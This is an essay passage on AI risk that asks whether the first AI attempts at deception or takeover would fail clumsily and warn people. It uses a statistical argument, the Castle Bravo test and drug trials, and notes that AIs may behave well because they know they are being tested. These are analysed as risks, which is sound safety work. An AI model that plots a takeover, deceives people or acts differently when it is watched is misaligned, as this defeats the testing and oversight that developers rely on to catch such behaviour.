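Some writers expect that the first AIs to try deceiving people or taking over will not be very good at it. Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher quoted in the same discussion as Christiano, suggests that AIs may start to deceive people before they can do it competently, which would give people some chances to learn. Carlsmith likewise expects that people might catch an AI attempting a takeover and learn from the attempt.

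There is a statistical reason to expect this if many AIs have such plans. Suppose 100 AIs each estimate how much preparation they need, and their estimates are right on average, with a standard deviation of 20% of the true amount. The lowest estimate will typically be about 50% too low (2.51 × 20%), so the first AI to act would be badly unprepared. With only three AIs, the lowest estimate would typically be about 17% too low, and the warning would be much less reliable. Many copies of one model might count as little more than a single AI, because they would tend to make the same mistakes.

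An AI's early plan could go badly wrong for the AI and still do great harm. As *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) recounts, the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb, which the United States tested in 1954, expected an explosion of 6 megatons. They had misunderstood their own device, and the explosion was 15 megatons. The unexpected fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation.

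People might also respond weakly to a warning. A reader of *Wizards and prophets of AI* predicts that developers would treat a failed plot as a bug, "patch" it and carry on until a later AI succeeded. The reader argues that a society careful enough to respond well to a warning would probably have been careful enough to avoid the problem. That is too pessimistic as a general rule, since drug companies do stop dangerous trials, as Pfizer did when it dropped torcetrapib. But other companies soon tested new molecules against the same target. That was reasonable in medicine, because each new trial could expose a bad drug before most patients took it, but the same approach would be dangerous with an AI that was getting better at avoiding detection.

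### The same argument applied to people

If first attempts usually fail in complex systems, people's first attempts to align a very capable AI, or give it goals that match what people want, should usually fail too. Developers can test their methods on weaker AIs, much as drug companies test candidate drugs in mice. But nobody knows how well those tests predict whether the methods will work on an AI that could overpower its developers.

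The tests may be worse than mouse experiments in one respect. Unlike a mouse, an AI may behave well because it knows it is being tested. Yudkowsky compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether you can trust them with a billion. *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies* points out that drug developers have to repeat their tests if the product or its intended use changes. By that standard, AI developers would need to redo much of their testing whenever a new model became substantially more capable.

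Carlsmith is more hopeful, because people sometimes get complicated things right the first time, as they did with the moon landing. He says engineers manage this by practising in safer conditions that are similar enough to the real ones, and that the main worry about AI is that such practice may be impossible. In his comments on *Irretrievability*, Marks agrees that there will be attempts where failure is irrecoverable, but thinks that work on weaker AIs can substantially change the odds. How much depends, in his view, on how much time developers have, how well they use it and how similar the weaker AIs are to the stronger ones. He thinks Yudkowsky's essay doesn't settle this, and he seems to be right, since we can't learn from failed space probes how similar one AI is to another.

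If the drug record is a good guide to first attempts, it should apply both to people's attempts to align an AI and to a misaligned AI's plans. If people had a 10% chance of aligning a very capable AI, and a misaligned AI had a 10% chance of carrying out its plan, the chance that the first such AI would be misaligned and succeed would be 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%. If developers built ten of them under the same conditions, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 61%. The risk would be lower than this if people learned from each failure, but it would be higher if the AIs learned from those failures.
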